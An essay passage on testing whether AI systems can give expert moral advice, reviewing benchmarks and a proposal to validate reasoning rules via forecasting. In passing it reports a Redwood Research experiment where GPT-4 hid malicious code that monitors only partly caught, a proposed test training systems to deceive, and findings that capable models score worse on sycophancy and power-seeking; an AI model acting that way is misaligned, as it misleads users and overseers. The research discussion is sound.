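Training from scratch is safer, but later opinions can still enter through a misdated book or a modern editor's preface. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages because they can insert present-day facts into old text. Developers can check for leaks by testing whether text from after the cutoff is harder for the model to predict. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Talkie needed 1.14 bits to encode each byte of earlier text and 1.61 for later text, so the later text was clearly harder to predict. But these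 figures are averages over all subjects, and a few pages about one moral question could change a model's verdict without visibly changing the averages.

Modest leakage could ruin the test. If it raised the mimic's success rate on the five corrected cases from 20% to 60%, four right answers would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 64. The councillor's probability that the system was an expert would rise from 10% to only 15%.

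Someone also has to decide which historical changes were corrections. Qiu and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the direction of progress, so their scoring rewards a model for being close to whatever views came later. A model from 1880 that came to favour eugenics would have scored well against the opinion of 1920. Marking the answers by today's opinion would avoid that mistake, but people in 1920 were confident in their opinions too. If most people today are wrong about the ethics of farming fish, a system that was right about it would lose marks.

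There are also few clear cases, and they overlap. Slavery, the subjection of women and bans on interracial marriage all denied one group the standing that another enjoyed. A system that recognized this wrong could judge all three correctly and still weigh fish against jobs poorly. If five cases all depended on the same idea, five right answers would be no stronger evidence than one. The likelihood ratio would be 4 instead of 1,024, and the councillor's confidence would rise to only 31% instead of 99%.

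### When the system disagrees

When an AI system is checked against moral judgments people already hold, the answers that would make it worth consulting also count against it. Suppose a councillor who has to vote consults a system that disagrees with her about some things. If it agreed with her about everything, she would learn nothing from it. But whenever it contradicts a judgment she is confident of, it looks wrong to her.

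When an AI system contradicts a person's confident moral judgment, how she should react depends on what she already believes about the system. Suppose that her confident judgments are right 98% of the time, that an expert is right 99% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If she knew the system was an expert, the odds would be about 2 to 1 that it was right and she was wrong. But suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is an expert, and a 90% chance that it is a mediocre system that is right 70% of the time. A single disagreement then lowers the chance that it is an expert to about 1%, and she should be about 95% sure that the system is wrong. Both reactions are reasonable given what she believed beforehand, so a real expert could fail her test without having made a mistake.

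She can partly escape the dilemma by using disagreements that she later resolves. Lohmar observes that people prepare for hard moral decisions by gathering facts, comparing cases, looking for their own biases and talking to people they respect. Afterwards they can often see what their first reaction missed. Lohmar concludes that a person will judge the question better after this preparation than she does now. If the system's first answer repeatedly matched the one the councillor reached after a week's thought, its early disagreements with her would count in its favour. She would have to do the thinking without its help, though, because otherwise the match might show only that it was persuasive. A more systematic version of this test would have systems predict people's considered judgments.

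### Short track records

People can misuse a track record even when the answers used to score it are all correct. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of investigators who toss a biased coin and try to work out how often it lands heads. Each investigator can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, they form their opinions only from their own tosses, while in another they also move towards the opinions of the people with the best records.

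When investigators followed those with the best records, the community became less accurate, and an investigator's prominence became a much worse guide to her accuracy. Some investigators had good records early on through luck, and others copied their opinions. Soon everyone's opinions were so similar that no one could tell from the records who was better. Accuracy improved greatly when investigators waited for fifty tosses before listening to anyone, and improved less when half of them chose at random whom to listen to. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model, by Bruner and Holman, in which people slowly learn whom to trust and end up consulting the reliable investigators.

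Huang's investigators are not novices, since they gather their own evidence, but early luck could also mislead people choosing between AI systems. A mimic with a 20% chance of getting each corrected case right has less than a 1% chance of getting at least four out of five right. If developers tested a hundred such mimics independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 49%. The developers could then advertise that mimic as able to recognize past moral errors. Waiting for a longer record worked best in the simulation, where a coin could be tossed again at any time, but clear cases of corrected moral error take generations to accumulate.

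## Testing moral reasoning in current language models

An expert and a mimic might both tell the councillor to vote against the salmon farm, but only the expert's verdict would depend on the facts about the fish, the workers and the town that make closure right. If she knew which considerations a system's verdict depended on, she could tell the two apart without waiting for public opinion to change. Researchers have therefore begun to test how language models reason about moral questions as well as what they conclude.

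In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar give another reason for the change. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral abilities. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowd workers. But reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, and combining their answers doesn't always produce a usable answer key. Suppose two of three council members think the fish suffer badly, two think that bad suffering would justify closing the farm, and two want to keep it open. Each member can be consistent, because only one has to hold both of the first two views, but the three majority views together are contradictory.

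Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a system is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. This standard suits people who have to cooperate despite disagreeing, but it is lower than the councillor needs. Two reasonable systems could give her opposite advice, and many reasonable people judge no better than she does.

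### Moral performance and moral competence

In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that advised closing a farm because the word "crowding" usually appears near condemnation in its training text might perform well without being competent.

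Competence matters to the councillor because nobody has written about her question, and a model that relies on familiar phrases may fail on it. But competence is less than expertise, since most decent adults respond to morally relevant considerations and few are far more reliable than everyone else.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's co-authors, explains in UAB Reporter (2026) that models have in effect memorised the moral tests that experts wrote for people, along with the commentary on them. The second, moral multidimensionality, is that the right answer depends on many considerations whose relevance varies with context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise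 party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The third, moral pluralism, is that standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, yet people all over the world use the same few models. May and his co-authors think no clever test can remove this difficulty, and they suggest a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

The paper proposes combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to make a model fail if it only mimics moral reasoning. It might use a case too strange to have a stock answer, such as the paper's example in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. A model that judged this case by its resemblance to incest could condemn it for reasons that do not apply. A confirmatory test is designed to find evidence of competence. For example, a tester could add a surprise party to a story about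 a lie and check whether the model both changes its verdict and gives the party as the reason.

Testers also have to vary the format of a question. May and his co-authors cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they were multiple choice or asked for a brief reply. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

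### One test item and two variants

Suppose a system reads this case. An inspector finds a parasite outbreak at a salmon farm, and the manager asks her to leave it out of the report that the council will read before voting on the farm's licence. May she leave it out?

Nearly everyone would say no, because the council would vote without knowing something important. A reworded version gives the inspector a name, mentions the vote first and says "not mention" instead of "leave out". These changes don't matter morally, so the answer should still be no. Another version keeps the original wording but adds that the council already has the full results on the outbreak and has asked the inspector to report only on other matters. The omission then misleads nobody, so the answer should be yes.

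| Original | Reworded | Council already knows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The verdict depends on whether the council is misled |
| No | Yes | Either | The wording affects the verdict |
| No | No | No | The system applies a rigid rule or has missed the new fact |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The system gives too little weight to misleading the council |
| Yes | Yes | No | The system responds to the new fact in the wrong direction |

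One correct pattern is weak evidence, since a system guessing at random would produce it one time in eight. The tester would need many items, and would have to ask each version several times because models do not always give the same answer. She would also have to read the reasons, because a system that departs from the correct pattern may have sensible grounds for doing so. For example, a system that answered no to all three versions might point out that residents read the report too and would not know about the outbreak.

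A system that only mimics moral reasoning could still pass if it had read about many similar omissions, but this becomes less likely as the tester changes more facts in less familiar cases. If a system kept responding correctly to every relevant change and ignoring every irrelevant one, its answers would depend on the considerations that make them right. That would be enough for the councillor's purposes, even if the system lacked understanding in some deeper sense.

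### How far consistency counts

To write the third version of the inspector's case, the tester had to know which fact would change the right answer. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tried to assume as little as possible about what is right. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each with a choice between two defensible actions. In one job, the model monitors an industrial site, detects a chemical leak, and can either intervene without the required approval or wait for a person to decide. They wrote every scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, from a contained leak to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran each combination 100 times.

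The researchers scored the models on four conditions. Verdict stability means that rewording does not change how often a model chooses an action. Monotonicity means that this frequency never reverses direction as the stakes rise. Decisiveness means that the model makes nearly the same choice every time. Pareto viability means that when the researchers added facts that settled the dilemma, so that everyone affected preferred one option and the relevant authorities permitted it, the model chose that option. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

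No model met all four conditions in all three jobs, and average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 out of 1. At one level of stakes, rewording alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.

The results also varied greatly between jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a case about how openly to answer a bank customer's questions. Three scripted scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern, but the gap is a reason not to trust an AI system on one kind of moral question just because it handled another kind well.

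The models did best on monotonicity, with only five of the 27 scores below 0.9. This is also the condition that the councillor could most easily test on her own question. She knows that more jobs cannot strengthen the case for closing the farm, so she could ask the system about the same farm with nine workers, then ninety, then nine hundred. If it recommended closure for nine and for nine hundred but not for ninety, she would know that it had made a mistake, even though she does not know whether the farm should close.

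A system could pass this test and still put the threshold in the wrong place. A system that would close any farm with fewer than five thousand workers and one that would close only farms with fewer than ten would both be monotonic, but they would give her opposite advice about a farm with ninety workers.

In the banking case, two models also behaved differently but scored almost the same. The customer wanted a direct answer about data policy, but the bank had told the model to send a link where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the answer and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 sent the link 85 to 90 per cent of the time and scored 0.80. Libert and colleagues intended this result, since they regard the four conditions as a minimum for any acceptable system, not a description of good conduct. A coherent reasoner can start from a false premise, such as that fish cannot suffer.

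Inconsistency is stronger evidence against a system than consistency is in its favour. Training a model to score well on consistency could even make its moral reasoning worse, because the easiest way to be consistent is to follow a rigid rule. In one banking case, Claude sometimes insisted on giving the direct answer even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would prefer to read the policy online.

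Coherence may also be lowest on the questions for which people most need advice. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury in which models chose between pairs of statements. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most worth choosing. A coherent model should choose a higher version at least as often as a lower one when each is paired with the same alternative. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, compared with 10 per cent for a model not yet trained as an assistant. The best models seemed less coherent on subjects further from those covered in their assistant training. The researchers have not yet tested whether this distance is the cause.

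### Picking out what matters

The inspector's case is only a few sentences long, and almost all of them matter, whereas the councillor's reports on the farm also describe the feed barges, the weather and the history of the company. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed used cases in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

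Kilov and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to identify for themselves the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The researchers' first experiment used twelve short cases from published datasets. For each case, they chose the best of four to six answers by members of the public, and 590 assessors compared the chosen answers with the models' answers. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, where its score corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of comparisons with the human answer.

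For the second experiment, the researchers took twelve cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited twelve professional moral philosophers, and again used only the best human answers. This time, 586 assessors rated three of the six models significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst and would have won about 41 per cent of comparisons. The other three did about as well as the public, and no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

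Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases make models look better than they are. This is plausible, but the second set of cases differed from the first in several ways. It was new to the models as well as noisy, and most of the assessors came from Britain instead of North America. Choosing the best human answers also made the models' task harder in both experiments.

The philosophers' results are more troubling for this kind of test. Assessors did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Either training in moral philosophy does not help with everyday dilemmas, or the assessors could not recognise the better answers. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because it measured good reasoning by the opinions of people who might be novices themselves, a difficulty Cholbi would expect.

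Lazar, who worked on that study, has since obtained a different result with a larger test that does not rely on human assessors. He and his colleagues generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000 and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat conversation or other distractions, and compared the new lists with the old ones. The lists barely changed, except for those of a very small model, which the distractions completely disrupted. The result may differ from the earlier one because newer models are better at ignoring distractions. But the test compares each model only with itself, so a model that overlooked the same important feature every time would do well. Lazar acknowledges that the test may also be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

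### Principled language

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of reasons models give. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at Stage 1, through respect for rules at Stage 4, to universal ethical principles at Stage 6. Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's own case of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The researchers asked for plain answers, step-by-step reasoning, and answers in the role of a moral philosopher. Another AI model assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage.

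Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent for human adults, most of whom reason at Stage 4 or below. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged Stage 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think models have learned from their training to talk like morally mature people without developing the reasoning behind such talk.

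The high stages alone do not establish this. Models learn from the finished writing of adults, so we have little reason to expect them to pass through the stages of childhood or to resemble an average person. A real moral expert might also reason from principles nearly all the time. Kasat and colleagues found that each model stayed at much the same stage across all six dilemmas, and infer that the models were not adapting their reasoning to the problem. But two answers at the same stage can rely on different universal principles, because the stage reflects the type of reason given and not its quality.

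Their more telling result is that models' reasons did not always match their choices. The two were broadly aligned in most models, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. If a model argues that human life matters more than property and then recommends that Heinz let his wife die, its stated reason does not support its choice. However, Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasoning, and people at the same stage can choose differently. Assigning a stage to a choice therefore takes some interpretation, which may explain part of the mismatch.

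A match also would not prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict, since a model can produce a suitable justification afterwards. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the papers they surveyed had checked for this.

### Marking models against philosophers

*MoReBench* provides the most detailed human standard, covering 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, professional philosophers wrote a rubric listing what a good analysis should consider and how important each point is. An AI judge checks a model's answer against every point. Even leading models earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks, which suggests that their answers overlooked a good deal.

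*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had to list everything relevant to a case, while the models had to write an ordinary analysis, which would leave some points out. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics captured 83.6 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0 per cent. In ordinary answers to the same cases, these models had covered about 70 per cent.

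Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the criteria in the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. When they rewrote these criteria, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points, so at least part of the original shortfall came from the rubrics.

Results from four much smaller models weaken the more optimistic reading. Their rubrics captured 81.2 to 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, although their ordinary answers scored below 60 per cent. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have learned most of the relevant moral considerations. It might also mean that a long list of standard considerations, such as harm, consent and fairness, covers most of what any philosopher would write about any case. The measure rewards relevant points but does not penalise irrelevant ones. The councillor also already knows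 that both the fish and the jobs matter, and listing such points is easier than weighing them against each other.

A human marking scheme is also limited as a test of moral expertise. A system could lose marks for correctly rejecting one of the philosophers' points, as it could with an answer key based on common opinion. It would also earn no marks for noticing a consideration that all the philosophers had missed.

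Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' rubrics with the models' in the 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have included the most points that the models had missed. Even in these cases, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's, across eleven models. The models' extra points may include both real insights and padding. GPT-5.4 helped identify which points each side's rubrics lacked, but this does not establish which of them deserve weight.

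## Success on checkable questions as evidence about moral ones

An AI system's moral advice often depends on predictions that people can check, such as how the salmon farm's ninety workers would fare if it closed. If the system correctly forecast what happened to workers after other closures, the councillor has good reason to trust its forecast for these workers. She might also take the much bigger step of treating its forecasting record as a sign that it reasons well in general, and trusting its moral judgment more as a result.

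### Predictions inside a moral argument

The councillor can split the system's argument into an empirical premise and a moral one:

1. Closing the farm would prevent severe suffering in a great many fish, and most of the workers would find similar jobs within two years.
2. If so, the council ought to close the farm.
3. Therefore, the council ought to close the farm.

Suppose she gives the empirical premise a probability of 0.7 and the moral premise 0.6, and that learning whether one is true would not change her confidence in the other. The argument needs both, and the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. She then learns that the system correctly predicted the effects of dozens of similar closures, and she raises the empirical premise to 0.95. The probability of both rises only to 0.57. Even certainty about the empirical premise would raise that probability only to 0.6, because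 the moral premise already assumes that the predictions come true.

The 0.57 is the probability that this argument is sound, not the probability that the farm should close. The council might have another good reason to close it, such as damage to wild salmon. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that closure would be right even if this argument failed, her overall probability that the farm should close is 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.70. But the extra 0.13 comes from her own moral views, not from the system's forecasts.

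She learns more from a failed prediction than from a successful one. If most of the workers at similar farms were still unemployed after two years, the argument would fail even if its moral premise was plausible. Accurate forecasting is therefore better at exposing bad moral arguments than at confirming good ones. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that people often bundle empirical claims with what look like pure value judgments. For example, opponents of women's entry into the professions claimed that women did not want to enter them and predicted that reform would make society worse. A trusted forecaster could have discredited these claims, but it would not have persuaded anyone who thought women belonged at home regardless of the consequences.

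Capital punishment divides people in a similar way. Good evidence about deterrence should sway people who support executions only because they think executions prevent murders. It is irrelevant to those who think that murderers deserve to die, or that the state may not kill prisoners even to save lives.

Some premises that look empirical also contain moral judgments. The town can count how many of the workers have jobs and what they earn. But if one of them earns more in a warehouse four hours away and sees his children only at weekends, whether he is better off depends partly on what makes a life go well. Likewise, judging whether a policy reduces suffering requires deciding how to compare a brief agony with years of mild discomfort. A system could therefore predict every event correctly and still be wrong about how well people or fish had fared.

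### Shulman's proposal

To learn anything about the moral premise from a system's forecasts, the councillor needs the kind of link to a checkable field that Nguyen's cognitive islands lack. Shulman has proposed a way to build one. He told 80,000 Hours that people can sometimes discipline a question that has no direct answer key by using questions that do. For example, a newspaper article can mislead its readers without containing a single false statement. One can show this by testing whether people who read it come away with false beliefs about matters of record, such as wheat production in Iowa. His proposal extends this idea to reasoning in general:

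1. Write down rules of reasoning in ordinary language. One of Shulman's examples is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another is to ask whether one would judge the evidence differently if it favoured the other political side.
2. Have AI systems follow different rules on questions with knowable answers, and measure which rules make them more accurate.
3. Choose a small, simple set of rules that works well. A huge rulebook could just list the answers its writers wanted.
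4. Train a system to deceive people while obeying every rule. If it fails, and an honest system following the same rules succeeds, the rules are hard to abuse.
5. Let systems that follow these rules answer the hard questions, including philosophical ones.

Current AI training already uses written rules. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, a model judges whether responses comply with principles such as not lying. Shulman also gives evidence that a single rule can make a large difference. He says that only about half the studies in prestigious scientific journals replicate, but that studies whose plans a journal accepted before anyone knew the results replicate about as often as they should. For the deception test, he cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to hide malicious code in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers' procedures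 for catching it worked only partly.

Shulman would test the rules on questions that were once matters of judgment before relying on them in philosophy. One such question is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have foreseen quantum mechanics. The evidence at the time did not settle this, so it resembles a philosophical question more than an arithmetic problem does. But Shulman notes that there has been only one history, so there are few independent questions of this kind. For example, a system trained on the answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible. Clear cases of corrected moral error are scarce and overlapping for much the same reason.

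*Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a version called "the Carl plan". Developers train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions". One system might give more weight to intuitions, favor simple theories over theories that fit the data closely, or rely more on judgments about particular cases than on general principles. The developers test which systems do best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask those systems the unverifiable questions. They could also combine the views of several top performers, in case one has a flaw the others lack.

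If developers compare whole systems, however, the winner may just be larger or have better training data. They could test the rules better by giving the same model different rules and measuring how its accuracy changes. Suppose the model forecasts better with a rule favouring simple theories than with one favouring strong intuitions about cases. With the first rule, it applies the principle that equal suffering matters equally whoever feels it and recommends closing the farm, but with the second it gives weight to the intuition that a town owes more to its workers than to its fish and recommends renewal. Shulman's proposal supports closure, but the councillor should agree only if simplicity is as good a guide in ethics as it is in forecasting.

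### The case for extending good method

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that stars which have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago already looking old. They arguably also know some less obvious philosophical truths, for example that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, is false. Evolution selected for reproduction, which favoured general intelligence, and some philosophical ability emerged as a side effect. Training AI systems to succeed in checkable fields might have the same side effect. Developers could also aim at good philosophy much more directly than evolution did.

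These examples do not support the proposal equally well. On the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, one reader objects that people know about the distant stars because of physics. A theory tested on things scientists can observe implies that the stars are still there, but no tested theory implies how to weigh salmon against jobs. The star example therefore shows that people can extend a tested theory to cases they cannot observe, which is different from trusting a method in one field because it works in another.

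Average utilitarianism is a better example, since nobody rejects it on the basis of physics. But anyone who doubts that people have moral knowledge will also doubt that they know average utilitarianism is false. Evolution also made people strongly inclined to favour their own group, which probably helped their ancestors whether or not it was fair to outsiders. If selection for practical success produced moral insight, it also produced some stubborn moral errors, and we can't use that success to tell the insights from the errors.

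In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger is more confident that such systems would come closer to those answers than humans do. Shulman's claim is also comparative, since he expects the tested rules to do "better than the way that we do it naively".

### Where the link could fail

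Good method may differ from field to field. Reasoning well in science may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, and it is unclear what would count as data in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could defeat the plan, but replies that if success in every checkable field is not enough, it is hard to see what could assure anyone that a system's philosophy was right. A commenter at Forethought answers that people can also look for relevant differences between science and ethics, adjust for them, and ask whether a system's rules are plausible in their own right.

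Another comment, apparently from the essay's author, suggests also testing the systems on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. This would help exclude a system whose methods worked in physics but led to absurd conclusions in ethics. But the test could not distinguish an expert from a mimic, since both would get such cases right.

Even if the right method is the same in every domain, its results may depend on a system's starting moral views. Imagine two systems that reason identically and differ only in how much they initially think a fish's suffering matters. They would give the same proofs and forecasts, because how much a fish's suffering matters doesn't affect how many fish die or how many workers find jobs. A forecasting test would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, even though they could give the councillor opposite advice.

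Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might produce accurate starting intuitions as well. People neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably would not make this mistake. This is plausible for errors that also show up in checkable fields. A system that handled large numbers properly would see that the suffering of 200,000 fish is far worse than that of 2,000, but it might still not know how bad it is for one fish to suffer.

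A developer could also build a system that reasons well about everything except morality. Shulman expects a market for something like this, because people who cherish a political or religious view may want an AI system that protects it. Such a system would apply ordinary standards to whether code will run or a tap will turn on, and a "contorted epistemology" to the sensitive subjects. Its record on code and taps would be excellent, but that record could not show the councillor whether the system applies the same standards when it discusses the farm.

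Good forecasting is stronger evidence that a system is a moral expert when fewer systems without moral expertise forecast well. Suppose that 90 per cent of moral experts and 80 per cent of other systems would pass a demanding forecasting test. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raises the probability that a system is a moral expert from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. If only 30 per cent of other systems would pass, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Nobody can measure these rates directly without first knowing which systems are moral experts. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare models' general capability with their answers to moral questions.

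### Capability and moral scores across models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared these scores with the models' results on ethics tests. Scores on the ETHICS dataset, in which models classify everyday conduct, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Math scores on the two main American college-entrance tests are about as closely correlated.

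Measures of behaviour gave the opposite result. More capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful and power-seeking choices (correlation −0.50), and on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer (−0.67). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed in size since. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while the other two tests measure how models tend to behave. For the councillor, this would mean that a more capable system is more likely to know what people consider wrong, but also more likely to tell her what she wants to hear.

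One would also expect the 0.82 if capable models were just better at learning the ordinary human judgments that make up the ETHICS answer key.

*MoReBench* used a more demanding moral test and found little relation between moral scores and capability. It compared 14 models' scores on the philosophers' rubrics with their results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. Correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.43 for final answers, and from −0.25 to 0.22 for the reasoning written before them. In several model families the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because small models write out more of their reasoning and so mention more of the points in the rubrics.

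The researchers infer that logical skill in science and mathematics may not transfer easily to moral questions. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is known for its performance in mathematics and coding but met only 27 per cent of the criteria for logical moral reasoning. However, that figure describes its preliminary reasoning, which developers of closed models usually release only in summary. In its final answers, Gemini met 67.5 per cent of the same criteria, slightly more than the average model. The sample was also small. All fourteen models were recent reasoning models, which probably differed less in ability than the models in the *Safetywashing* study, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

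Kasat and colleagues found that larger models tended to give reasons at higher Kohlberg stages, but every model's average lay between Stage 5 and Stage 6. More usefully, they found that the mismatch between models' reasons and their choices was largest in some mid-sized models and smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Greater capability may therefore help to remove some of this incoherence.

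Other studies compare models' moral views with the public's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It measured how much weight each model gave to nine factors and compared these weights with those implied by 40 million human decisions. Larger models were closer to the human average. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21 per cent, and at that rate a model would have to be a thousand times larger to halve it. But the factors included social status and physical fitness. A moral expert might ignore these, and so be further from the average than a model that gave them as much weight as people did.

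Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong people's conduct was in 116 short scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Within most companies' model families, the more capable models' ratings were further from the public's. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis calls his results preliminary, and he inferred the trend from a plot of the models' scores without testing it separately.

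The two studies used different questions and human samples, so their results may not conflict. Neither could show whether capable models judge better. Capable models that move away from public opinion may be avoiding its mistakes, or their developers may have trained them towards other values. Kirgis suggests, for instance, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately reward. If models instead move towards public opinion, they may be learning moral truths that most people know, or only learning what most people think. Models could also follow a common trend because they were trained on much of the same text. *Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes this explanation for the finding that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow.

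Capable models can also be overconfident. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that high-performing series, including Claude 4.5 and GPT, gave overconfident answers to moral dilemmas even where their preferences diverged from the human consensus. The paper judged overconfidence against how divided people were, and a moral expert could reasonably be confident about a question that divides the public. Still, the councillor's system called the question of the farm "not close", and she should not take that as a sign of expertise.

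None of these studies tests Shulman's proposal, because they compare models that differ in size, training data and developer all at once. Researchers could try a small version by giving one current model several sets of written rules and ranking the sets by how much they improved its forecasts. They could then check whether the highest-ranked sets also made the model less likely to reverse a moral verdict when someone reworded the question. If they did, the councillor would have some evidence that rules which improve forecasts also reduce at least one kind of moral error.

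## Checking an AI's moral arguments

A system's forecasts are little help in judging whether the moral premise of its argument is true, so the councillor might try to judge the argument itself. Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a novice in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the novice sees that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the novice infers from how two experts argue that one of them knows more. For example, one expert might answer every point the other makes, while her own points go unanswered. A novice who can't judge the answers can still take this as a sign that the first expert knows the subject better and is more likely to be right.

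Direct justification requires the novice to judge every premise and inference. Indirect justification only requires her to notice which objections go unanswered, but this is harder with AI systems than with people because a language model can produce some reply to almost any objection. If two models argued about the salmon farm, neither would run out of answers, and the councillor would have to decide whether the answers were any good. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a weaker sign of expertise, but warns that well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right.

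### Which steps the councillor can check

Suppose the system argues as follows:

1. If the council renews the licence, crowding and parasites will make 200,000 salmon suffer severely.
2. The only benefit of renewal is that ninety workers avoid up to two years of disruption.
3. That disruption is a lesser harm than the suffering of the salmon.
4. It is wrong to make animals suffer severely in order to spare people a lesser harm.
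5. Therefore, it would be wrong to renew the licence.

| Step | Can the councillor check it? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Partly. She can check the reports of injuries and parasites, but not how much a salmon feels |
| 2 | Partly. She can look for other benefits now, and the town will later see who finds work |
| 3 | No. She asked the system because she could not make this comparison |
| 4 | Only by using her own moral judgment |
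| 5 | Yes. It follows from the other four |

The argument is valid, and she may well accept the fourth step. But the third step is her original question in different words. The argument helps her see where she needs an expert, but she still has to trust the system on that step.

### Moral theorems

Longer arguments also contain inferences that a novice can't follow. A formal proof solves this problem because it starts from exactly stated assumptions, called axioms, and every later step follows a fixed rule. A simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

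Moral philosophy has some important theorems. The economist John Harsanyi published one of the best known in 1955. It has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
2. Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
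3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

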